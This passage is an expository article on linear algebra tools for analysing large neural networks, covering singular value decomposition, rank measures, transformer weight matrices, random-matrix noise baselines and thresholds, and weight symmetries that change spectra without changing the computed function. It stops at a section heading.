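# Linear algebra tools for understanding large neural networks: low-rank structure, spectra and random matrices

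## What is a spectrum, and which matrices in a large model have one?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on examples. A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Nearly all its weights are in a few hundred rectangular tables, or matrices, and running the model consists mostly of multiplying lists of numbers by them. The most useful linear algebra tool here for summarising a big matrix is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits the matrix into simple pieces and ranks them by strength. The full list of strengths is the spectrum of the matrix. Random matrix theory, a branch of probability, lets us compare this spectrum with that of a matrix of pure noise, which the Marchenko–Pastur law gives for large matrices.

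Researchers use these tools to compress models, follow training, compare a model before and after further training, and look for the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. These uses need different amounts of evidence. A spectrum describes a matrix exactly. The claim that a spectrum predicts a model's performance is empirical and may not hold for other models. To show that one piece of a matrix causes a behaviour, researchers have to change that piece and observe the effect. People can easily mistake the description for evidence of a cause, partly because the mathematics is so tidy.

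### A matrix as a stretch

A matrix with m rows and n columns turns a list of n numbers (a vector) into a list of m numbers. For example, the matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) turns (x, y) into (3x, 4x + 5y). The inputs of length 1 form a circle, and A maps them to an ellipse whose longest radius is 6.71 and whose shortest is 2.24. A sends (0.71, 0.71) to the tip of the long axis and (0.71, −0.71) to the tip of the short one. These two inputs are perpendicular, and so are their outputs. *Randomized matrix computations* (Kireeva and Tropp, 2024) explains that a matrix of any size likewise sends a sphere of inputs to an ellipsoid, stretched a lot along some axes and hardly at all along others.

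The lengths 6.71 and 2.24 are the singular values of A. The two special inputs are its right singular vectors, written v₁ and v₂, and the directions of their outputs are its left singular vectors, u₁ and u₂. The SVD puts these together:

A = 6.71 · u₁v₁ᵀ + 2.24 · u₂v₂ᵀ

Each term is a rank-one piece, a matrix that responds to only one input direction and produces output along only one direction. For A, the strong piece has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and the weak piece has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The two pieces add up to A. In general, the number of terms equals the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions.

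Eigenvalues are easy to confuse with singular values. An eigenvector is a direction that a square matrix rescales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. The eigenvalues of A are 3 and 5, but neither is the most that A can stretch a vector. Symmetric matrices, whose entries mirror each other across the diagonal, have perpendicular eigenvectors, and their singular values are the absolute values of their eigenvalues. To compute the singular values of A by hand, we can multiply its transpose by A and take the square roots of the eigenvalues of the result. The product AᵀA is symmetric, with rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Its eigenvalues are 45 and 5, so the singular values of A are 6.71 and 2.24. Weight matrices are rarely symmetric and often not square, so people report singular values for weights and eigenvalues for matrices that are symmetric by construction.

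### Keeping only the strong pieces

The squared entries of A add up to 9 + 16 + 25 = 50, and so do its squared singular values, 45 and 5. These two sums are equal for every matrix, and their value is called the squared Frobenius norm. Dropping the weak piece of A therefore leaves a rank-one approximation with 45/50, or 90%, of the squared norm.

No other rank-one matrix comes closer to A. This follows from the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, which states that among all matrices of rank r or less, the sum of the r strongest pieces has the smallest squared error, equal to the sum of the squared singular values left out. To prove this, suppose B is any matrix of rank r or less. B sends at least n − r perpendicular directions to zero, so A − B acts on those directions exactly as A does. The squared size of a matrix equals the total squared length of its outputs over any full set of perpendicular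 unit inputs, so the squared error of B is at least the total squared length of A's outputs for unit inputs along those n − r directions. That total is at least the sum of A's n − r smallest squared singular values, which is the squared error of the truncated SVD. In the example, a rank-one matrix sends at least one direction to zero, and A stretches every direction by a factor of at least √5 ≈ 2.24, so the squared error cannot fall below 5.

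The best low-rank approximation is unique only when there is a gap between the last singular value kept and the first one dropped. If the two are equal, many choices of direction do equally well. If they are nearly equal, a slight change in the matrix can greatly change the singular vectors. This matters when interpreting individual singular vectors.

Percentages of squared size can also make an approximation look better than it is. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning*, write the relative error as the square root of the missing share, so keeping 90% of the squared size leaves an error 32% as large as the matrix, and keeping 99% leaves 10%. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) warns of the opposite problem, where the measure makes a good approximation look poor. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix might contain a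 rank-one signal of strength 1 plus independent noise of about 0.01 per entry. The noise has a squared size of about 100, but it is spread over so many directions that it stretches none of them by much more than 0.63. The signal is the strongest direction in the matrix, yet approximating the matrix by the true signal leaves a squared error of about 100, barely better than the 101 left by a matrix of zeros.

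### How many directions?

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. The matrix A has rank 2. Rank is nearly useless for trained networks because a tiny perturbation can change it, and a weight matrix full of small irregularities almost always has the highest rank its shape allows. Researchers therefore mainly use two other counts that are less sensitive to small singular values.

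Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For A this is 50/45, or 1.11. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) proposed another measure, effective rank, for signal processing. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives a probability distribution, and the effective rank is the exponential of its entropy. The singular values of A are in the ratio 3 to 1, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.56 and the effective rank is 1.75. Effective rank therefore puts A closer to having two directions than stable rank does.

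Both numbers are correct, but stable rank squares the singular values and compares them with the largest, so weak directions add almost nothing to it. Effective rank uses the unsquared values, so weak directions count for more. The gap can be much wider. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) considers a matrix whose singular values halve at each step (1, ½, ¼ and so on). However large the matrix, its stable rank never exceeds 4/3, while its effective rank approaches 4 as the matrix grows. The paper also shows that deleting a column can raise the stable rank, which never happens with ordinary rank. This is possible because one very large singular value can bring the stable rank close to 1. For example, a diagonal matrix with a hundred 1s and a single 10 has a stable rank of 2 and an effective rank of about 89. Deleting the column with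 the 10 raises both to 100.

Usage also varies, so a reported figure means little without its formula. Some authors call the stable rank "effective rank" or "numerical rank", as Ipsen and Saibaba note, and others compute the entropy from squared singular values, which gives 1.38 for A.

### The matrices inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks each one up in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector per token in the vocabulary. That vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each position in the text that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the resulting vector into a score for each possible next token.

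A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. A query matrix and a key matrix each produce a vector at every position, and the match between one position's query and another's key decides how much the first takes from the second. What it takes is a third vector, which the value matrix produces, and the attention output matrix writes the result back into the residual stream. Attention does this in several parallel "heads", each working with its own slice of the matrices. The second part, the feed-forward block, treats each position separately. In most recent models it computes

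W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x ]

where SiLU is a smooth function that pushes negative numbers towards zero and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. That makes seven matrices per layer, the same seven that *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) lists for its test models.

The table gives the sizes of these matrices, written as outputs by inputs, in two models from Meta's Llama 3 family. The sizes follow from the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and the family's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

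| Matrix | Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | Llama 3 405B (126 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, unembedding | 128,256 tokens, width 4,096 | 128,256 tokens, width 16,384 |
| Query, attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,384 × 16,384 |
| Key, value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 1,024 × 16,384 |
| Gate, up | 14,336 × 4,096 | 53,248 × 16,384 |
| Down | 4,096 × 14,336 | 16,384 × 53,248 |

The smaller model has 226 matrices and about 8 billion weights, some 70% of them in the feed-forward blocks. Its key and value matrices are narrow because, as in many models, groups of query heads share one key head and one value head. In the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, 28 query heads share 4 key and value heads, so the key and value vectors have 512 entries against a model width of 3,584, as calculated in *Reviser* (2026). The models in *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) use a single matrix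 for both embedding and unembedding. DeepSeek V3 replaces the feed-forward block in most layers with a set of smaller "experts". It also passes the inputs to attention through spaces of 1,536 and 512 dimensions, although the model is 7,168 wide (*LIMINAL*, 2025). The combined map through such a bottleneck has low rank regardless of training.

Even in a plain model, the spectrum depends on what we count as one matrix. Pythia-70m, a small model often used in experiments, has a width of 512 and 8 attention heads per layer. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the query weights of each head as a separate 512 by 64 matrix. Stacking the eight heads gives one 512 by 512 matrix with a different spectrum. An SVD of any of these matrices describes only one linear step. It leaves out the SiLU, the matching of queries with keys, and the vectors of scaling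 factors used to normalise the residual stream before it enters each part of the model.

### Four things to decompose

The weights are the most convenient matrices to study, since anyone who can download a model can decompose them without running it. Their spectrum shows which inputs a matrix could amplify and which it would nearly erase, but not which inputs it actually receives. The squared size of a matrix equals its average squared output when inputs vary equally in every direction, but the inputs inside a trained model don't vary this way. If every input to A lay along (1, −1), the strong piece of A would output zero each time. The best rank-one approximation keeps only that piece, so it would get every output completely wrong despite having 90% of the squared size.

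The activation covariance matrix describes how the vectors entering or leaving a layer vary. To compute it, researchers run the model on many texts, record the vector x at that layer for each token, subtract the mean, and average the products xxᵀ. The matrix is symmetric. Its eigenvectors are the directions along which the activations vary, and its eigenvalues are the variances along those directions. Some authors don't subtract the mean, in which case a large mean can show up as a dominant direction. The matrix is an estimate that depends on the chosen texts. Ipsen and Saibaba report that, for independent Gaussian samples, the number needed for a relative error ε grows as the ratio of the total variance to the largest eigenvalue, divided by ε². If the total variance is 50 times the largest eigenvalue, an error of 10% takes on the order of 5,000 samples, whether the vectors have 500 entries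 or 16,000. Neighbouring tokens in a text are far from independent, so real measurements need more samples.

Weights and activations can have quite different spectra, even when the weights act directly on those activations, so a finding about one is no evidence about the other. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models with varied settings and computed the effective rank of each unembedding matrix and of the final-layer activations that feed into it. The two ranks showed little correlation. Changing the batch size, the amount of text processed per training step, changed the effective rank of the unembedding matrix a good deal but hardly affected that of the activations.

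Changes in the weights show what training altered. One such change is a single gradient, the direction in which a small step raises the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) fastest, so that training steps the opposite way. Another is a weight difference, the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. A gradient for one matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, one per token, so a gradient from only a few tokens must have low rank. Optimisers usually average gradients over many steps, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026) tracked the singular values of those averages in models from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. After a short initial phase, the values settled at levels that depended on the type of layer and the size of the model. Kim and colleagues studied a longer stretch of training, the fine-tuning of a robot-control model. Capturing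 99% of the squared size of its updates took between a fifth and nine tenths of the available directions, depending on the module and the data. This is a difficulty for LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that permits only low-rank changes. A weight difference can also reveal changes that are hard to see in the full weights, since a small change barely moves the large singular values of the matrix it modifies.

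The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Its eigenvectors are directions in which the weights can move, and its eigenvalues measure the curvature of the loss along them. Moving a distance t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by about λt²/2, in addition to any change due to the slope. The Hessian can therefore be used to predict which changes to a model would hurt and which would have almost no effect, at least for small steps and on the data that define the loss. For an 8-billion-weight model it has 64 billion billion entries, which is too many to store, so researchers estimate its eigenvalues from products of the Hessian with vectors, often by the Lanczos method.

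For a single linear layer under squared error, the Hessian for each row of weights is proportional to the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x, which is the second-moment matrix of the layer's input activations. This relation does not hold for deep networks, but many practical approximations to the Hessian start from it.

### What an SVD costs

An exact SVD of an m by n matrix takes a number of operations proportional to mn times the smaller of m and n. For a gate matrix in Llama 3 8B, that product is about 240 billion, and computing the SVD once is routine. For a gate matrix in the 405B model, the product is nearly 60 times larger, and the model has hundreds of such matrices. Recomputing the decompositions at every training step would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

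Randomised SVD avoids most of the computation when only the strongest pieces matter. It multiplies the matrix by a batch of random vectors. Each output is a mixture of the left singular vectors, weighted by random coefficients times the singular values, so the outputs lean towards the directions with large singular values. The method then finds perpendicular unit vectors that span these outputs, projects the big matrix onto them, and runs an exact SVD on the resulting small matrix. Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, found that it is often enough to use 5 or 10 more random vectors than the number of pieces wanted. With s random vectors, the amount of computation is proportional to mns. For that gate matrix with s = 201, this is about a twentieth of what an exact SVD needs. Kireeva and Tropp give a guarantee that the expected squared error is at most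 1 + r/(s − r − 1) times the best possible at rank r. For r = 100 and s = 201 the factor is 2, which hardly matters if the discarded singular values are tiny.

Basic randomised SVD can fail badly when the trailing singular values are not tiny. In *Randomized algorithms for low-rank matrix approximation*, Tropp and Webber (2023) built a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix with quickly shrinking singular values and added noise of about 0.002 to each entry. The noise gave the matrix a long tail of singular values reaching up to 0.4. The top-left entry was 1.001, but randomised SVD reproduced it as 0.270 with 100 random vectors and 0.779 with 1,000. Block Krylov iteration reduces this error by multiplying by the matrix and its transpose several times, which magnifies the strong directions relative to the weak ones, and keeping all the intermediate results. It returned 0.999 with 100 vectors and five multiplications.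 Weight matrices usually have long tails of middling singular values too, so the choice of algorithm matters for them. *NuMuon* (2026), a training method that repeatedly needs the leading singular vectors of large matrices, uses block Krylov iteration to compute them.

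## What would the spectrum look like if a matrix were pure noise?

Before training, most of a network's weight matrices contain only independent random numbers. Such a matrix has no structure, yet its singular values are far from equal, so some directions look much stronger than others. To judge whether the spectrum of a trained matrix reflects learning, we first need to know how widely noise alone spreads the singular values.

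### Why noise has a predictable spectrum

A query matrix in Llama 3 8B is 4,096 by 4,096. We can model pure noise as a matrix of that size whose entries are drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1/4096, so a typical entry has magnitude about 1/64, or 0.016. If we choose an input of length 1 without looking at the matrix, the output also has a length very close to 1. But the singular vectors depend on the matrix, and they include the inputs it stretches most and least. In 4,096 dimensions, there are enough different directions that the matrix roughly doubles the length of some inputs and shrinks others almost to zero.

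These inputs change with every draw, but the singular values hardly do. The squared singular values have the same sum as the matrix's nearly 17 million squared entries, and random variations in so many independent terms mostly cancel. With Gaussian entries the total is 4,096, give or take about 1.4, so the average squared singular value is almost exactly 1. The average fourth power settles near 2 in the same way, and the averages of higher powers settle near their own fixed values. Together these averages determine the whole distribution.

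The physicist Eugene Wigner found the first law for the spectrum of a pure-noise matrix in the 1950s, while using random symmetric matrices to model the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. If the entries are independent apart from the symmetry, with mean 0 and variance 1/n, the eigenvalues of a large n by n matrix follow the density √(4 − x²)/(2π) between −2 and 2. This density is called the Wigner semicircle, and it is a natural comparison for symmetric matrices such as the Hessian.

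The Marchenko–Pastur law of 1967 covers rectangular matrices. Suppose a matrix has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and write c for m/n. The law assumes that the entries are independent, with mean 0 and the same variance 1/n, and that m and n grow while c stays fixed. The singular values s then fill the range from 1 − √c to 1 + √c, with density

√(4c − (s² − 1 − c)²) / (πcs)

The entries need not be Gaussian. If their variance is σ² instead of 1/n, every singular value is multiplied by σ√n, which puts the upper edge at σ(√m + √n).

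For the square matrix, c = 1 and the density simplifies to √(4 − s²)/π, a quarter-circle from 0 to 2. A 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, the size of a key matrix in Llama 3 8B, has c = 1/4, so with the same entry variance its singular values range from 0.5 to 1.5. The edge formula also gives the maximum factor by which the noise in the earlier 1,000 by 1,000 example could stretch a vector, 2 × 0.01 × √1000 = 0.63.

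These spreads also lower the stable rank and the effective rank. The square noise matrix has a stable rank of 4096/4 = 1,024 and an effective rank of about 3,300, even though it favours no direction in advance. A stable rank of a quarter of the width is therefore not evidence that training has compressed the matrix.

The eigenvalues of an estimated covariance matrix spread out in the same way. Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives the example of ten independent variables, each with variance 1. A typical sample of ten observations produces covariance eigenvalues ranging from 0.003 to 3.07, although the true eigenvalues are all 1. The same happens when an activation covariance matrix is estimated from too few tokens.

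### Adding a signal

Now add a rank-one signal t·uvᵀ to the square noise matrix X, where t is the strength of the signal, and u and v are unit vectors unrelated to the noise. Suppose the sum has a singular value z above the noise range, with singular vectors ũ and ṽ. By the definition of singular vectors,

zũ = Xṽ + t(v·ṽ)u  and  zṽ = Xᵀũ + t(u·ũ)v

We can solve these equations for ũ and ṽ and then measure their overlaps with u and v. Because u and v are unrelated to the noise, they are spread evenly over its singular vectors, so only an average over the noise spectrum matters:

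u·ũ = t g(z)(v·ṽ)  and  v·ṽ = t g(z)(u·ũ)

The function g(z) is the average of z/(z² − s²) over the noise singular values s. Both equations can hold with nonzero overlaps only if t g(z) = 1. For square noise, g(z) equals 1 at the edge, z = 2, and falls towards 0 as z grows. If t is below 1, this condition has no solution and the signal produces no outlier. If t is above 1, it has exactly one solution, z = t + 1/t.

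*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves this for a wide class of noise matrices and any fixed number of signals. It also derives how much of the signal survives in the singular vectors. For square noise, the squared overlap between ṽ and v is 1 − 1/t² above the threshold and 0 below it.

| Signal strength t | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the signal |
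|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.25 | 2.05 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.94 |

This detection threshold, also called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, also matters in fine-tuning with LoRA. For a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, the threshold is c^(1/4), or about 0.71. A signal of strength 1 appears in the spectrum at 1.58. Its squared overlap is 0.6 for the output direction and 0.375 for the input direction, which has four times as many entries.

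Noise increases an outlier's singular value and rotates its singular vectors away from those of the signal. A signal of strength 2 appears as 2.5, and a quarter of the squared length of each singular vector is noise. Closer to the edge of the noise spectrum, the vectors are mostly noise even when the outlier comes from a real signal. Researchers who interpret the singular vectors of an outlier at 2.05, for example, are working with vectors that are only about a third signal by squared length.

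An outlier is evidence of structure, but the structure can be trivial. If the entries of the square matrix have a mean of 1/32 of a standard deviation instead of 0, the shift is a rank-one signal of strength 2, with every entry of u and v equal. It produces an outlier at 2.5, although the only structure in the matrix is a slight bias towards positive numbers.

A matrix can have structure even if its spectrum has no outlier. A signal of strength 0.9 leaves no visible trace in the spectrum, but if the input is v, the signal contributes 0.9 to the output along u, while the noise contributes only about 0.016. Someone who knew to try that input would find the signal at once, and the next layer could easily use it. Johnstone describes a similar case in finance, where the economist Brown simulated stock returns driven by four common factors of realistic strength. Only the strongest factor stood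 out in the spectrum of the estimated covariance matrix, and Harding later showed that the other three were below the detection threshold.

### How sharp is the edge?

The Marchenko–Pastur law holds exactly only in the limit of infinite size. In a finite noise matrix, the largest singular value varies slightly around the edge, following the Tracy–Widom distribution. The variation in the largest covariance eigenvalue shrinks as n^(−2/3), faster than the n^(−1/2) usual in statistics, because neighbouring eigenvalues repel each other, which restricts how far the largest one can move.

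Johnstone gives an example with ten observations of ten variables. The upper edge for the covariance eigenvalues is 4, but under pure noise there is still a 6% chance that the largest eigenvalue is 4.25 or more. In a 4,096 by 4,096 noise matrix, the largest singular value stays much closer to the edge, which is 2. It averages about 1.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, and it exceeds 2.005 only about once in a hundred draws. An outlier at 2.05 is therefore overwhelming evidence against pure noise, even though it is only 2.5% above the edge.

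If all 226 matrices in Llama 3 8B were noise, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 11 of them, so a survey of a whole model needs a stricter cut-off. The Tracy–Widom distribution applies only when very large entries are rare. When the entries come from a distribution with very heavy tails, a few huge entries determine the top of the spectrum.

### Gaps between singular values

Another test for noise ignores the overall shape of the spectrum and looks at the gaps between neighbouring singular values. Analysts first rescale the spectrum so that the average gap is 1 everywhere. If the values were independent random points, small gaps would be common, and about 9.5% of gaps would be shorter than a tenth of the average. In a random matrix the values repel each other, and the gaps s closely follow the Wigner surmise:

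p(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4)

Only 0.8% of gaps are then shorter than a tenth of the average gap. Unlike the Marchenko–Pastur law, this pattern is nearly the same for many kinds of random matrix.

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, applied the test to trained image classifiers, from small networks with 512-unit layers to the much larger AlexNet and VGG19. In every layer they tested, the gaps were consistent with the Wigner surmise, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.99. The number of singular values in longer stretches of the spectrum also varied about as little as random matrix theory predicts. In a noise matrix, the entries of a singular vector look like independent Gaussian draws, a pattern called the Porter–Thomas distribution. Most singular vectors in the trained networks were consistent with this pattern too. In the dense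 layers of the ordinarily trained networks, the exceptions were mainly the vectors with the largest singular values.

A weight matrix can pass tests for noise even when training has changed it in a way that matters. Thamm and colleagues trained one network in a "lazy" regime, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. The network classified 50.4% of test images correctly, against 55.2% for an ordinarily trained one, and its second hidden layer passed all the noise tests. When they put the starting weights back into that layer alone, accuracy fell to 42.3%. The change from training was too small to detect against the original noise, but when they subtracted the starting weights, the leading singular vectors of the difference matrix were clearly not random. These results are a reason for caution about their conclusion that most of each matrix contains no relevant information.

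They also point out a more basic limit, which is that a test for noise can miss learned weights. Suppose a network with random weights labels the training data, and a second network learns to copy those weights perfectly. The second network's weights would pass every such test, even though it learned all of them.

Random-matrix gap statistics are so common that we learn little about what a matrix does from finding them in it. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (Baskerville, 2023) reports them in the Hessians of real networks too. A mismatch would be more informative, since it could mean the matrix is made of blocks that don't interact.

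### Where to cut

To remove noise from a matrix, people choose a cutoff and discard every singular value below it. The cutoff must be above the upper edge of the noise range to recover the signal accurately.

If a signal of strength t in square noise produces an outlier at t + 1/t, discarding the outlier's rank-one piece loses the whole signal, a squared error of t². Keeping it leaves a squared error of 2 + 3/t², because the piece is too large and points in slightly the wrong direction. Just above the detection threshold, the error is about 5 if the piece is kept, compared with about 1 if it is discarded. The two errors are equal when t² = 3, which puts the outlier at √3 + 1/√3 = 4/√3, or about 2.309.

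Gavish and Donoho (2013) proved in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* that this rule is the best fixed cut-off for large matrices with a low-rank signal. For a matrix four times as wide as it is tall, the cut-off is 1.758, compared with a noise edge of 1.5. If the noise level of a square matrix is unknown, the cut-off is 2.858 times the median singular value. This agrees with the known-noise cut-off of 2.309 because the median of the quarter-circle is 0.808. In a square matrix, an outlier between the noise edge at 2 and the cut-off at 2.309 is evidence of a signal, but including it makes the reconstruction worse.

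Shrinking the outliers works better than keeping or discarding them. A signal of true strength t = 2 has an observed singular value of 2.5, but shrinking it to 1.5 rather than 2 gives the smallest error, because the observed singular vectors are partly wrong. Gavish and Donoho report that the best shrinkage rule has a worst-case error of 2 per signal in these units, against 3 for their cut-off and 5 for keeping every true signal. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) applies a related idea to networks, removing small and intermediate singular values and reducing the large ones to undo the inflation from noise.

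All of these rules need an estimate of the noise level. *Estimation of the number of spiked eigenvalues in a covariance matrix* (Ke, Ma and Lin, 2020) proposes a method, BEMA, that by default uses only the middle 60% of the eigenvalues, because a few strong signals hardly affect them. BEMA fits the Marchenko–Pastur law to these eigenvalues, computes the upper edge and adds a Tracy–Widom margin. In a simulation with ten signals and a true noise variance of 2, it estimated the variance as 2.04.

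Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, compared BEMA with Gaussian broadening, which smooths the whole spectrum into a curve and fits the Marchenko–Pastur density to it. The two methods usually gave similar results on three small image classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent. In the second layer of one network trained on handwritten digits, BEMA counted 20 signals among 512 singular values and Gaussian broadening counted 17. When the network was trained on a harder set of colour photographs, the counts were 95 and 112. Removing the singular values that either method classed as noise from every layer of another network left its accuracy at 76.3%.

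To compare the thresholds, Nishikawa and colleagues estimated how closely the retained singular vectors match those of the true signal. That estimate uses the same noise model as the thresholds, so it cannot test whether the model fits trained weights. A more direct test is to remove the supposed noise and run the network. In a digit classifier, removing the singular values inside the noise range lowered accuracy from 98.3% to 94.2%, more than tripling the error rate, so at least some of the supposed noise was useful.

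### Where the baseline fails

Finite size is the mildest problem. When Nishikawa and colleagues added known signals to simulated 100 by 200 noise matrices, the squared overlaps matched the theory to within about 0.001 on average. For the large matrices in a language model, the assumptions about their entries matter much more than their size.

Unequal variances can create outliers even when the entries are independent. If we multiply one row of the square noise matrix by 3, the matrix gains a singular value of about 3.18. Smaller differences spread over many rows widen the bulk instead. *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields* (2026) therefore compares transformer matrices with versions whose rows, columns or both have been rescaled to remove such differences. One version of BEMA also allows unequal variances, which it assumes follow a gamma distribution.

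Instead of using the Marchenko–Pastur formula, some researchers shuffle the entries of the trained matrix and compute the spectrum of the result. Shuffling keeps the exact set of weights, including any very large ones. Outliers caused by a few huge entries therefore survive the shuffle, and *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses this to identify them. But shuffling also mixes entries from rows of different scales. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (2026) found that about 96% of 168 matrices from a small Qwen2.5 language model went further beyond the noise range than their shuffled copies, and differences in row scale could account for part of that. Flipping the sign of each entry at random would be a stricter comparison, because it leaves every magnitude in place.

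Weight decay undermines the idea that the bulk is left over from the start of training. This common technique shrinks every weight slightly at each step, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the decay strength. According to *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), the variance contributed by the starting weights shrinks as (1 − ηλ)^(2t) after t steps, while random variation in the gradients adds new variance. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, only about 0.25% of the original variance remains after 100,000 steps, and the upper edge of the original noise falls from 2 to about 0.1. Any bulk wider than that must come from the updates, whose entries depend on the data and need not be independent. Thamm and colleagues trained their 512-unit networks without weight decay, so their interpretation of the bulk as leftover starting noise may not apply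 to language models.

When the starting variance is no longer a guide, analysts have to estimate the noise level from the trained matrix itself, which makes the test partly circular. Suppose training adds a component that is spread over all directions and has the same variance as the noise. The bulk then extends to 2.83 instead of 2, and the Marchenko–Pastur law still fits perfectly with twice the variance. An analyst relying on this fit would classify the whole matrix as noise, although half of its squared size was learned. The detection threshold also rises from 1 to 1.41, so signals with strengths between those values no longer stand out. Thamm and colleagues make the fit even more flexible by setting the lower edge to the smallest observed singular value and fitting the upper edge separately from the variance.

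For these reasons, some recent work treats the baseline as a working assumption. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) describes "noise plus a low-rank signal" as a modelling device, not a claim about trained networks. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates the noise variance from the median of each trained matrix and warns that components below the threshold may not all be noise.

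## How far can a weight spectrum change while the model computes the same thing?

Even with a perfect noise baseline, the spectrum of one weight matrix can mislead. A model's behaviour depends on how its matrices combine, and many sets of matrices compute exactly the same function, some with very different spectra.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention head turns the residual stream vectors x and y at two positions into a query W_Q x and a key W_K y. Apart from a fixed scale factor, the score for the pair is the dot product xᵀW_QᵀW_K y, which depends on the two matrices only through W_QᵀW_K. We can therefore multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix M, and W_K by the inverse transpose of M:

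(MW_Q)ᵀ(M⁻ᵀW_K) = W_QᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀW_K = W_QᵀW_K

Suppose W_Q and W_K are both the 2 by 2 identity matrix, with singular values 1 and 1. If M is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1, the singular values of both matrices become 10 and 0.1. The stable rank of each falls from 2 to 1.0001, yet every attention score stays the same. We can give a full-rank query matrix any nonzero singular values we like. If its SVD is USVᵀ, choosing M = DS⁻¹Uᵀ turns the query matrix into DVᵀ, whose singular values are the entries of the diagonal matrix D.

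The value and output matrices have the same freedom, because a head's contribution to the residual stream depends on them only through the product W_O W_V. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists both freedoms for every head, along with reordering the heads. For almost all weights, these are the only changes to the weights of plain attention that leave its computation the same.

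Many current models use rotary position encoding, which leaves less freedom to change the query and key weights. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score for two tokens a distance τ apart becomes xᵀW_QᵀR(τ)W_K y, where R(τ) contains the rotations, and M cancels only if it commutes with them. Tran, Bui and colleagues proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) that M can then only rotate and rescale each pair separately. For a head with 128 entries, this leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. Rotating the pairs doesn't change the singular values of W_Q, but rescaling them does. In a head with four entries, for example, M could multiply one pair by 10 and the other by 0.1.

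*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that, in plain attention, query heads that share a key head must share M. In models that normalise each query and key before comparing them, we can multiply W_Q alone by any positive number without changing the scores.

### Normalisation and feed-forward layers

Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The model computes the same thing if we multiply each column of the next matrix by the corresponding gain and then set all the gains to 1. In attention, the query, key and value matrices all take the same scaled vector as input, so all three change.

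Rescaling a row or column can create or remove an outlier. Tripling one row of the square noise matrix in the previous section produced a singular value of 3.18, and tripling a column does the same. A single gain of 3 would therefore produce an outlier in a model file that folds the gains into the weights, but not in one that stores them separately.

In a gated feed-forward block, we can multiply row j of W_up by any nonzero number c and divide column j of W_down by c without changing the block's output. This doesn't work for rows of W_gate, because SiLU's output is not proportional to its input. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output from 0.73 to 1.76. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 of these free scales in every layer, and changing one can change a spectrum greatly. If its up matrix were pure noise, the stable rank would be about 1,740, and multiplying a single row by 100 would reduce that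 to about 2.4. The down matrix's spectrum would hardly change, because only one of its 14,336 columns would shrink.

Engineers use such rescalings when they compress models, for example to even out the weights before rounding them. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that rescaling can change which attention heads a later pruning step removes. Multiplying W_Q by c divides its gradient by c, so any ranking of heads by gradient size depends on c. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, the rankings from two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier disagreed about four of the 22 heads to remove. After pruning, one version had an accuracy of 94.84% and the other 50.92%, close to guessing.

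### Rotating the residual stream

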